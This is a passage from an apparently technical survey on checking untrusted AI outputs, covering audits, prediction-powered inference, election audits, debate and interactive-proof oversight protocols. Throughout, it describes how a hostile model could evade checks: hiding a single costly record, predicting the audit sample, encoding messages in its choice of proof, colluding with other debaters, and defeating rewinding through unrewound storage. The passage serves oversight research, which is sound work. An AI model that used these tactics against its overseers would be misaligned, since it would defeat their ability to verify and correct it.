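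To test an account, the checker looks at that account's positions. If any bit is 0, the account is not on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the account may be on the list, or adding other accounts may have set the same bits. The second case is a false positive, which here only causes an unnecessary lookup. With ten hash functions and half the bits set to 1, an unlisted account produces a false positive with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000.

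*A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) analyzes a version of the Bloom filter that uses a machine-learning model to save memory. The model gives each item a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter immediately returns "possibly listed". Otherwise it checks a smaller, ordinary Bloom filter called the backup. The program that builds the filter runs the model on every listed item and adds those that score below the threshold to the backup.

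Every listed item therefore either reaches the threshold or is in the backup, so the filter can't miss it. This holds however bad the model is. If the model gives every listed item a low score, the backup holds the whole list. But the model must always give the same item the same score. If a listed item scores high when the program builds the filter and low when the checker tests it, it isn't in the backup and the filter can miss it. The designer therefore has to freeze the model and make its scores deterministic.

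False positives are harder to control. If the model wrongly accepts a share *a* of the unlisted items that people ask about, and the backup wrongly accepts a share *b* of the rest, the overall rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, and *a* depends on which items people ask about. In Mitzenmacher's example, the items are numbers below a million. The list contains 500 numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 scattered elsewhere. The model accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000, so it wrongly accepts about 500 numbers. Queries spread evenly over the whole range hit one of these about 0.05% of the time, and queries spread evenly below 100,000 do so about 0.5% of the time. (Mitzenmacher prints 0.02% and 0.2%, but 500 out of a million is 0.05%.) Someone who asks only about unlisted numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 gets a false positive every time.

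Testing the filter on sample queries predicts its later performance only if later queries come from the same source, and an attacker's queries don't. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes earlier attacks in which the attacker finds one false positive and makes small changes to it, or alters a feature that the model relies on, such as the "s" in "https". The damage depends on what the filter is for. False positives can make lookups in the RocksDB database up to eight times slower. If an email system uses a filter to recognize approved senders, a false positive lets spam through, even though the filter never misses an approved sender.

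Almashaqbeh and colleagues don't let the model accept an item by itself. In one of their designs, the model only chooses which of two backup filters gives the answer, and each filter scrambles the item with a secret key before testing it. The chance that a new hostile query produces a false positive is essentially no more than the higher of the two filters' own false positive rates. This holds even if the attacker has corrupted the model's training data, because the filters don't use that data. The guarantee requires the keys to stay secret and standard cryptography to be sound. The second filter can take as much memory as the first, which offsets some of the memory the model saves. The designer also has to size the filters after seeing how the model divides the list, since a hostile model could send nearly everything to one filter and overfill it.

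The theorem covers only queries that the attacker hasn't tried before. An attacker who has found a false positive can keep repeating it. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, tested this kind of attack on ordinary learned filters. They recorded the false positives among five million queries, then mixed them into the next five million. As the share of repeated queries rose from 2% to 10%, the learned filters made more errors. An adaptive filter, which corrects each false positive after the first lookup exposes it, kept a low and nearly constant error rate, up to 1,000 times lower than the others'.

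On queries that resembled the training data, the learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives than the alternatives. But running the model made each query up to 10,000 times slower. A checker that uses a learned filter to avoid slow lookups could easily spend more time running the model than it saves.

### Sampling the skipped records

Suppose the model has listed 9,000 of the 10,000 records as safe to skip, and the checker inspects 300 of these at random. If 1% of the 9,000 are bad, each inspection has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so the checker finds at least one bad record with probability of about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. If only one of the 9,000 is bad, the checker has a 300/9,000, or 3.3%, chance of finding it.

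| Bad records among the 9,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 90 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad record among the 9,000 on the skip list, the checker would have to inspect 8,550 of them. With the 1,000 records that were never on the list, the work would take 9,550 minutes, so the model's help would save less than 5% of the full check.

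Finding no bad records in a sample of 300 is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the skipped records are bad, but almost no evidence that none are. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable if each bad record is a $50 error. The sample offers very little protection if a single record could hide a payment that would bankrupt the company, and a hostile model that takes this into account will hide only one such record.

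Repeating the audit helps only if the damage from missed records is small or reversible. If the model hides one bad record every week and the checker draws a new sample each time, the chance of catching at least one within a year is about 83%. On average, 29 bad records get through before the checker catches one.

A better approach is to check more where an error would cost more. Suppose 200 of the skipped records are payments of over $1 million. Checking all 200, plus 100 of the others at random, takes the same five hours as checking 300 at random, and no bad payment of that size can get through. The checker itself has to read the amounts from the records, because if the model supplied them, it could label the worst payment as small. Some proof systems instead encode a computation so that a single error shows up in many places, where a few random checks are likely to find it.

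### Estimating an average with any predictor

Random samples are more useful when the question is about an average. Suppose someone wants to know what share of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are correct. People have time to grade only 400, but a second AI model, the judge, can grade them all. The judge's mistakes would affect the result if its grades were used alone, and using only the 400 human grades would waste the judge's work.

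Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let *Yᵢ* be 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *fᵢ* be the judge's grade for it. Over all *N* answers:

average of *Y* = average of *f* + average of (*Y* − *f*)

The first term on the right needs no human work. The second is the judge's average error, which the *n* human grades can estimate. The prediction-powered estimate is therefore:

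estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* (all answers) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) (answers graded by people)

If people grade a random sample of answers, the judge's average error on that sample equals its true average error, on average over all possible samples. The judge's grades then cancel out, leaving the true average of *Y*. This works for any judge whose grades don't depend on which answers people will grade.

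The quality of the judge affects only the margin of error. For a fixed set of answers, the 95% interval is approximately:

estimate ± 1.96 × √((1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*)

Here *S*² is the variance of the judge's errors, so it depends on how much they differ from one answer to another. In the following table, 70% of the chatbot's answers are correct.

| Judge | Average grade | Average correction | 95% interval |
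|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 70% ± 4.4 |
| Wrong on 10% of answers, equally in both directions | 70% | 0 | 70% ± 3.0 |
| Marks every answer correct | 100% | −30 | 70% ± 4.4 |
| Grades by coin toss | 50% | +20 | 70% ± 6.5 |
| Reverses every grade | 30% | +40 | 70% ± 8.8 |

The estimate from any one sample will differ somewhat from 70%, but it is not biased toward the judge's answer. With the good judge, 400 human grades are as informative as about 800 without a judge. The judge that marks everything correct doesn't change the margin of error, because subtracting the same number from every human grade leaves their variance unchanged. The worst judge doubles the margin of error.

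A later version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number *λ*, estimated from the human grades. If the judge grades at random, *λ* is near 0 and the margin returns to about 4.4 points. If *λ* can be negative, even the judge that reverses every grade is useful, because reversing its grades gives the right ones. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), Mozer shows that both formulas match methods that survey statisticians have used for decades, the older one since the 1970s.

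An unbiased estimate can still be useless for rare failures. Of the 9,000 skipped records in the earlier example, one is bad. Suppose the model predicts that all are clean, and the checker examines a random sample of 300. The checker has a 29 in 30 chance of missing the bad record and estimating that there are none, and a 1 in 30 chance of finding it and estimating that there are 30. The average estimate is one, which is correct. But when the checker misses the bad record, the model has no errors in the sample, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on the large-sample approximation behind this false certainty, but these don't make the bad record easier to find.

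Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each group, as Mozer points out. Suppose two chatbots are both right 70% of the time, and a judge overrates the first by 10 points but grades the second correctly. If each chatbot gave half of the answers and the analyst applies a single correction to all of them, that correction is −5 points. The estimates are then 75% and 65%, a 10-point difference between equally accurate chatbots. Collecting more human grades doesn't reduce this false difference, but estimating the judge's error separately for each chatbot removes it.

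Researchers now widely use these methods to evaluate AI systems, with AI judges providing most of the grades. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of this work assumes the choice of what people grade doesn't depend on earlier results. Ranking systems often break this assumption by collecting more human comparisons between models that seem close. The paper develops ranking intervals that remain valid in that case.

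### Auditing an election count

Elections are the most developed example of using an untrusted count to reduce the work of a trusted check. A machine reads the paper ballots and reports a winner. In a risk-limiting audit, people then read randomly selected ballots by hand until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner lost. The limit holds whether the wrong result came from honest mistakes, software bugs or deliberate fraud.

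In their example, 10,000 people vote, and the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The machine has also recorded how it read each ballot. With a risk limit of 10%, the auditors can stop after 96 ballots if every one matches its record.

Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so if the 500-vote lead is false, the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total. In that case, the chance of drawing 96 ballots without finding a misread one would be 0.975^96, or about 9%.

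The machine's records greatly reduce the number of ballots auditors must check. Without them, the auditors can only draw ballots and see who is ahead in the sample. If the winner has 52% of the vote in a two-way race, Lindeman and Stark expect this to take 3,860 ballots. With accurate records for each ballot, their rule needs 120. In general, halving the margin of victory roughly doubles the number of ballots needed with records and quadruples it without them (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*).

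If the records are wrong, the audit takes longer. In the 10,000-ballot example, each sampled ballot that the machine moved from the runner-up to the winner adds 140 ballots to the required sample. A machine could therefore report the right winner and still waste the auditors' time. If it misreads 1% of ballots in this way, a sample of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one such ballot. The extra work may lead to a full count, but the audit changes the reported winner only if that count disagrees with the machine, so it never overturns a correct result.

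Checking a fixed percentage of the ballots gives no such guarantee, as *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains. The number of ballots needed depends on the margin and on the errors the auditors find, so no single percentage suits every election.

Sampling works well here because many ballots must be wrong before the result is wrong, but in some elections one wrong ballot is enough. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) describes an election with 60 ballots in which voters rank four candidates and each round of counting eliminates the weakest. The winner leads by four votes in the final round, but changing a single ballot would change who is eliminated first and who wins. To have a 90% chance of finding one misread ballot, the auditors would have to inspect 54 of the 60, which is the same difficulty as with the single bad record.

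About fifteen US states require or authorize risk-limiting audits, according to Ek and colleagues. How much counting these audits save depends heavily on how a state keeps its records. Georgia's 2022 audit compared whole batches of ballots and counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that the ONEAudit method would have needed about 1,300 cards. For the November 2026 midterms, Georgia audited 20 contests and counted more than a million ballots by hand (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026).

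### Conditions for a random check

A random check fails if the model can predict which 300 records the checker will inspect, because it can then hide any number of bad records among the other 8,700. The model must therefore submit its skip list before the checker draws the sample, and must have no access to the source of randomness. Ek and colleagues similarly require voting machines to commit to their ballot records before the audit starts.

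The checkers also need a fixed rule for when to stop. If they drew new samples until one showed no errors, they would eventually accept almost any skip list. Lindeman and Stark give a less obvious case, in which auditors draw a batch of ballots and sort them by precinct to save walking. The auditors must read the whole batch before deciding whether to stop, because otherwise the precincts that come first have too much influence.

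The human readings have to be correct as well. If graders mark 3% too many answers correct, the prediction-powered estimate is about 3 points too high, and the interval doesn't allow for this. Graders who see the model's answer first may make this kind of mistake. An election audit likewise depends on the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

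Finally, the sample has to come from the whole set the conclusion covers. A clean sample of last month's skipped records guarantees nothing about this month's, because the model may behave differently. Even listing the whole set can be difficult. If a voting machine reports 200 ballots in a box that actually holds 400, auditors who draw numbers from 1 to 200 can never select the other 200. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in these counts can invalidate the audit if they are about as large as the margin of victory. The usual remedy is to count the ballots in every box by hand, which can take far longer than the audit.

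Fuller and colleagues instead treat the machine's count of the ballots in each box as an untrusted hint. Officials first get rough counts without relying on the machine, for example by weighing the ballots, and reject any machine count that is too far from the rough one. They then choose boxes at random, giving larger boxes a higher chance, and count the ballots in those boxes exactly. If every exact count is close to the machine's, the remaining errors are probably small, and the audit's risk limit includes the chance that they aren't. Under the paper's model, this would make an audit that uses individual ballot records about 438 times faster for a California election with a 3% margin.

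### Why matching known totals isn't enough

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how a hostile model can pass a test that compares its predictions with known facts instead of checking them at random. Suppose doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. They give an AI model new information that divides patients into two groups, one with 40% of the patients and the other with 60%, and ask how many in each group need treatment.

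In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, but the model reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known total. The doctors then treat all of the larger group and none of the smaller, so nobody who needs treatment gets it.

A few individual checks would expose the false claim. If two-thirds of the larger group needed treatment, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen members needed it would be (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000. But in Fudenberg and Liang's setting, the doctors can't make such checks because they don't know how the new information relates to individual patients' needs. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the model can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the model's information only separates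 1% of patients from the rest, the model can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. It can't get the doctors to treat the other 99%, because they would have to believe that at least half of that group needs treatment, which contradicts the known total.

The limit is weaker when about half of all patients need treatment, because the model can then plausibly recommend treating either group. The limit also counts every mistake equally, however serious. A verifier that lets a model skip at most 90 records, instead of 9,000, can miss at most 90 bad ones, but one of those could still be a payment large enough to bankrupt the company. Limiting the total value of the skipped records would cap that loss, provided the verifier adds up the amounts itself.

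## Proof systems in which a weak verifier questions an untrusted prover

When a claim has no certificate short enough to read, a verifier can still learn a lot by questioning the untrusted model, called the prover. Most of the theory of these exchanges comes from cryptography, and AI safety researchers have been adapting it since 2018 to claims that depend on human judgment. Its theorems are about whether the verifier accepts a false claim, but a hostile prover can also do harm with a true answer.

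### Choosing among valid answers

Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagined a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and wants to destroy civilization. It lives in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter that its owner programs. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it can't affect humans, and the genie wants to be released more than anything. The owner can therefore demand solutions that a program can check, such as a proof of a theorem.

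If the filter lets any valid proof through, the genie can't pass off an invalid one, but it still chooses which valid proof to send. The proof it picks might contain an encoded threat or a message that manipulates the reader. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also do something destructive when someone runs it. If the genie has a million valid proofs to choose from, its choice alone can carry a message of about 20 bits.

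Christiano's remedy was to have the filter report only whether the genie found a valid proof, always after exactly ten minutes so that the genie can't send signals through its timing. The owner then reconstructs a proof by putting each question to a new genie. The owner first determines the length of the shortest proof the genies can find, then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, whether one begins with 00, and so on. A genie can't get a false "yes" because the filter requires a valid proof. It can only withhold a proof, which would lose it its chance of release. If every genie does its best, the owner gets the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, which no genie selected.

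This takes up to two questions per bit, but random constraints make it much faster. Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining proofs, so *k* constraints leave about *N*/2^*k* of *N* proofs. The owner finds the number of constraints that leaves about one proof, and only then lets a genie send a whole proof. For a proof of a trillion bits, finding the length by repeated halving takes about 40 questions, and finding the number of constraints takes about 40 more.

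Commenters objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating. Each could predict that the others reason as it does, and all could answer "no" unless the proof contains a particular harmful message, so the owner would receive the first proof that contains it. Christiano replied that some genies would have to sacrifice themselves, and that the others could offer them nothing in return. But a genie that took over the world might be able to undo its punishment, and genies might commit to cooperating before they know which of them will be punished. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

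Part of the idea works without the genies' incentives. A verifier can limit a hostile model's influence by asking questions with only one right answer, or by adding its own random constraints until only one valid answer remains. This doesn't help if most valid answers are harmful. Christiano gives the example of asking for a cure for cancer, which would be dangerous if almost all cures would also wipe out humanity.

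### Interactive proofs

Suppose a verifier who can't tell red from green wants to know whether two otherwise identical balls differ in color. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colors differ, the prover is always right. If the colors match, the prover can only guess because it can't see the coin, so its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

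An interactive proof is an exchange of this kind that is complete, and sound against any prover, however powerful. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a fast verifier can check any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The honest prover may also need exponential time. Later "doubly-efficient" proofs cover shorter computations. In these, the honest prover finishes in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

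*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes one application to machine learning, called self-proving models. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, who introduced them in 2024, train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier through an interactive proof. Soundness holds as usual, but completeness holds only on average over the inputs, so the model may be unable to prove some of its correct answers. The method also requires an existing interactive proof for the computation.

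Many tasks that people want to oversee have no such proof. The classical methods translate each step of a computation into algebra, which nobody can do for a step like "ask a lawyer whether this clause is fair". Theorists call the lawyer an oracle, meaning something that returns answers without showing how it reached them. A laboratory test or a web search can also be an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's, are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle.

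A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is reasonable because the oracle represents human judgment, which nobody has a formula for.

### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second prover that argues against the first. Suppose a computation has about a million steps, some of which require human judgment, and the first prover, A, claims to know the result. A states what the computation had produced by the halfway point, and the second prover, B, says which half contains a mistake. The two repeat this on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the verifier checks it directly, asking a human if necessary.

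If A's result is false, at least one half must contain a mistake, and an honest B that has done the computation can identify which. If all of A's claims are true, B can only lead the verifier to a correct step. The method works with any oracle because the verifier queries the oracle directly.

In the original theory, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T* for a computation of *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. In one version, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to a single step, and the verifier reads only that step. This version allows cross-examination, in which the parties question separate copies of a debater, which they can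 get by querying the same model without the earlier messages in its context.

People don't always agree, so another version treats human judgment as a probability. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If B objects, the verifier asks raters, and A loses if the share who find a clear flaw is too far from 75%.

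This version requires that small errors in the judgments don't add up to a large one. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kδ*, for some constant *K*. The number of ratings grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol still give about 20 million ratings for the one disputed step.

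More seriously, the guarantee against false claims assumes an honest opponent. If A lies and B says nothing, the verifier has no step to check and accepts the lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting A's output after training, without human feedback, as long as B doesn't object. Two copies of one model with a shared goal could get any falsehood accepted, so debate, like Drexler's arrangement, depends on the models not colluding. Chen and colleagues add that the debaters must have equal abilities and the right incentives.

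An honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks the argument for a false conclusion into many plausible steps, arranged so that finding the faulty one would take exponentially long. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't show where the argument fails. If the argument attacks a true claim, the verifier may reject the claim even though an honest debater defended it, which is a failure of completeness. The verifier could ignore long arguments whose steps nobody has been able to check, but it would then ignore honest ones too.

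The doubly-efficient theorems avoid this problem by covering only claims that a debater can support with written reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. An honest opponent can redo each step and find the first mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle a powerful system whose conclusions have no such written justification. In 2025, some of the same researchers proposed a variant, prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscation.

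### One prover and a few spot checks

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that without an honest opponent, no proof system can efficiently verify every computation that uses an oracle. For example, if the oracle is a person who must judge each of 10,000 records, a single false answer from the prover can change the result, and a few spot checks will probably miss it.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the kind of computation. They call a computation *ε*-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers leaves its output the same. After each change, the computation recomputes any later questions that depend on earlier answers. *ε*-robustness is a property of the task, unlike the robustness of an algorithm, which limits how much a bad hint can worsen the algorithm's performance.

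Suppose a company wants to know whether human raters would accept most of a chatbot's 10,000 answers, and they would in fact accept only 3,500. To show a majority, the prover has to misreport at least 1,501 judgments, or about 15% of them. If the verifier asks raters about 20 randomly chosen answers, the chance that it misses every false report is 0.85^20, or about 4%. With 86 answers, the chance is below one in a million. The same 86 checks would be enough for ten million answers if the prover still had to misreport 15% of them.

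In general, *q* random checks miss all the false reports with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*q*. This is at most about 14% when *q* = 2/*ε*, so the verifier needs a number of checks proportional to 1/*ε*. The random audits described earlier use the same arithmetic, but a single bad record could matter in those audits, whereas any set of false reports small enough to go undetected here is too small to change the result.

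### Holding the prover to its answers

As with a skip list, the prover has to commit to its answers before the verifier chooses which ones to check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover commits with a hash tree. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it must be practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The prover computes the fingerprint of each answer, then of each pair of fingerprints, and continues until only one is left, which it sends to the verifier. To reveal one of a million answers later, it also sends the roughly 20 other fingerprints the verifier needs to recompute the final one from that answer. If the prover has changed the answer since committing, the result won't match the fingerprint it sent earlier.

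The prover must also prove that it knows a complete list of answers that matches the fingerprint and produces the claimed result. It does this with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which doesn't require the verifier to read the list. The verifier then picks 2/*ε* positions at random, has the prover reveal those answers, and compares each with the oracle's answer. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and repeated runs lower that probability.

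A prover with unlimited computing power could find two texts with the same fingerprint, so this protocol is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Two other protocols are sound against any prover. The simpler one requires that no question depend on the answer to another. The other allows questions to come in stages, as when a doctor orders a second test because of the result of the first.

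Stages give the prover another way to cheat, because it can use one slightly false list of early answers to justify the final result and a different one to justify the later questions. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum of each stage's answers, a summary based on an error-correcting code. Many lists can have the same checksum, but at most one of them is close to the list that the verifier is testing against. The verifier then works backward, checking that the answers lead to the result, then that the earlier answers lead to the last stage's questions, and so on to the first questions, which depend only on the input.

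Chen and colleagues' fourth protocol requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can describe, but it doesn't need a robust computation. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, it has at least a 99.99999% chance of detecting a difference between them, so one oracle query is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the verifier must then query it at points that don't correspond to any record. Someone the verifier trusts has to supply the values at those points, which a human judge can't do.

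| Protocol | Sound against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | 1/*ε* | *εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n* | *D* |
| Robust, questions in *d* stages | Any prover | *d*/*ε* | *d*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *dD* |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Polynomial-time provers | 1/*ε* | 1/*ε* + *n* | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | *n* | log *n* |

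Here *ℓ* is the number of oracle calls in the full computation, *D* is the length of its longest chain of steps, and *n* is the length of the input. The entries leave out constants, most logarithmic factors and the effect of the chosen error probability.

The term *εℓD* can make the first two protocols slow. With a million oracle calls and *ε* = 0.15, *εℓ* is 150,000. But a computation that tolerates 15% false answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the designer can run the protocol with *ε* = 0.001, which reduces *εℓ* to 1,000 but raises 1/*ε* from about 7 to 1,000. Lowering *ε* this way makes sense if the oracle is a database, but probably not if it is a lawyer.

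### Rewinding the model

A verifier that controls the computer running the model doesn't need a hash tree. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the model answers the second question with no memory of the first.

Suppose the verifier saves the state just after the model has worked out a million answers. If the saved state includes the model's source of randomness, it already determines what the model will reply when asked for any one of them. The replies therefore form a fixed list, even though the model never sends the whole list. Some replies may be false, but they can't depend on which other answers the verifier asks for. The hash tree also prevents this dependence.

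Keeping two provers apart has a similar effect to rewinding, but the standard conversion to two provers makes the check much weaker. If a verifier makes 100 queries and rejects false claims two-thirds of the time, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to reject them 0.7% of the time in a single run. Rewinding doesn't weaken the check. The theorem also holds for any strategy the model fixes in advance, so the silent coordination that worried Christiano's commenters can't help it prove something false.

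Guan and colleagues' main theorem covers any computation that is *ε*-robust on the given input. The verifier first processes a description of the computation, once for all inputs. Its running time after that grows with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/*ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it makes about 1.8/*ε* oracle queries. The honest model's running time is proportional to the size of the computation when *ε* isn't very small. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the model has unlimited computing power, and 13 runs reduce this to below one in a million.

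The protocol uses no cryptography, an advantage that has become more important. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 against the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. They also cite a later paper that builds on those results to attack elliptic-curve cryptography in less than exponential time. None of this work breaks hash trees, but a proof system without cryptographic assumptions isn't exposed to such discoveries.

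Soundness fails if the model has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file could record the first question, read the file after the verifier restores the agent's state, and adapt its next answer. It could do the same with a network connection or a second running copy of itself. The verifier therefore has to trust the software that saves and restores the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the verifier also has to trust the company to restore it faithfully.

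### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol requires on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a classifier to recognize a digit from only six of the image's nonzero pixels, and it was correct for 59.4% of random selections. The oracle takes a selection of pixels and a candidate digit, and returns whether the classifier chooses that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many selections from one image and returns whether the classifier chooses the candidate for more than half of them.

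They used 50 images, with 256 to about 67 million selections (2^8 to 2^26) per image. The median *ε* was between 0.30 and 0.32. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion in every case, and the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries.

| Selections | Verifier's queries | Time to compute directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 |
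| 65,536 | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

The verifier became faster than direct computation only at about seven million selections. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct computation, but the prover took almost 60 times as long. These comparisons understate the possible savings because Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each oracle query was only a table lookup. If each query took a person one minute, 80 queries would take 80 minutes and 67 million would take about 128 years.

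The experiment doesn't show that the prover is useful for this task, because a verifier could estimate the majority by sampling about 80 selections itself, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the computation in this experiment did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected images for which *ε* was at least 1/8 in the smallest computation, so the results don't show how common robustness is.

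In a second experiment, they adapted Flock, a recent cryptographic system for proving that a batch of hash computations is correct. Replacing its commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. A cheating prover can normally retry in private until it gets favorable challenges, but a rewound model gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees.

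### Checking without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the verifier shouldn't see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know whether an AI system was right to call someone fit to work at heights, without reading that person's medical records. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that some computations that use an oracle have no such proof, even if the verifier may run for much longer than the computation takes.

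The argument uses a table of random zeros and ones, with 2^*m* rows and *m* columns. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and that row's label is the secret. About 37% of large tables have no such row. A cheating prover can then choose any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave as an honest prover does. The verifier can catch this only by looking up an entry in the chosen row, which requires giving the oracle that row's label. A verifier that reliably catches cheating must therefore learn the label, and it would learn an honest prover's secret in the same way.

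The rows could be molecules and the columns laboratory tests. A company trying to prove that its secret drug candidate passes every test can't let a partner repeat a test without handing over the molecule. A robust computation doesn't solve this, because even a single spot check may reveal the whole structure. Debate doesn't solve it either, because a dishonest debater who knows the secret can reveal it, and if only the honest debater knows it, the same impossibility result applies.

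Chiesa and colleagues have the oracle sign its answers. The laboratory adds a digital signature to each test result, and the prover then shows, without revealing the results, that it has validly signed ones that support the claim. The verifier's work is also small, and the method requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. It does require a secure hash function and a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key secret. It also may not save any human work, because a model's prediction of what a doctor would say doesn't carry the doctor's signature. In debate, a model can make such predictions, and the verifier consults the doctor only about a disputed step.

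### Which oversight tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols. One of their motivating examples, checking a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, appears not to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same example and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one bad clause makes the contract unacceptable, one false answer can change the verdict. The same is true of a search for a single security flaw or forbidden payment.

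Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but does little against a prover that can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose five lawyers judge each of a contract's 1,000 clauses, giving 5,000 answers. Three false answers about one clause, or 0.06% of the total, are enough to change the verdict. With 101 lawyers per clause, it takes 51 false answers out of 101,000, or 0.05%. The verifier would need about 4,000 spot checks, while a lawyer could read all 1,000 clauses once.

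Redundancy works better when the verdict depends on only a few questions, but then the verifier may be able to ask them itself. The protocols look most useful for long computations that combine many judgments, where no small group of judgments decides the result. The caffeine review could be one if changing any 5% of the decisions about which studies to include would not change its conclusion, but not if a single large study determined the result.

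The verifier also has to know *ε* before it can decide how many checks to make. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated it from all the answers, which a real verifier wouldn't have. If raters accept a chatbot's answers 49.9% of the time, a prover could fake a majority by misreporting very few judgments. The designer can deal with this by requiring a stronger claim than necessary. If the prover must commit to a list in which at least 65% of the answers are marked acceptable, and spot checks show that fewer than 15% of the entries are false, the true share must be above 50%. A chatbot with a true share of 55% would then fail, so the verifier gives up some completeness to remain sound.

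All of these protocols also assume that someone can write down the computation, including what to ask the human judges and how to combine their answers. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks for which nobody can do this is an open problem.

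## Experiments on speculative decoding

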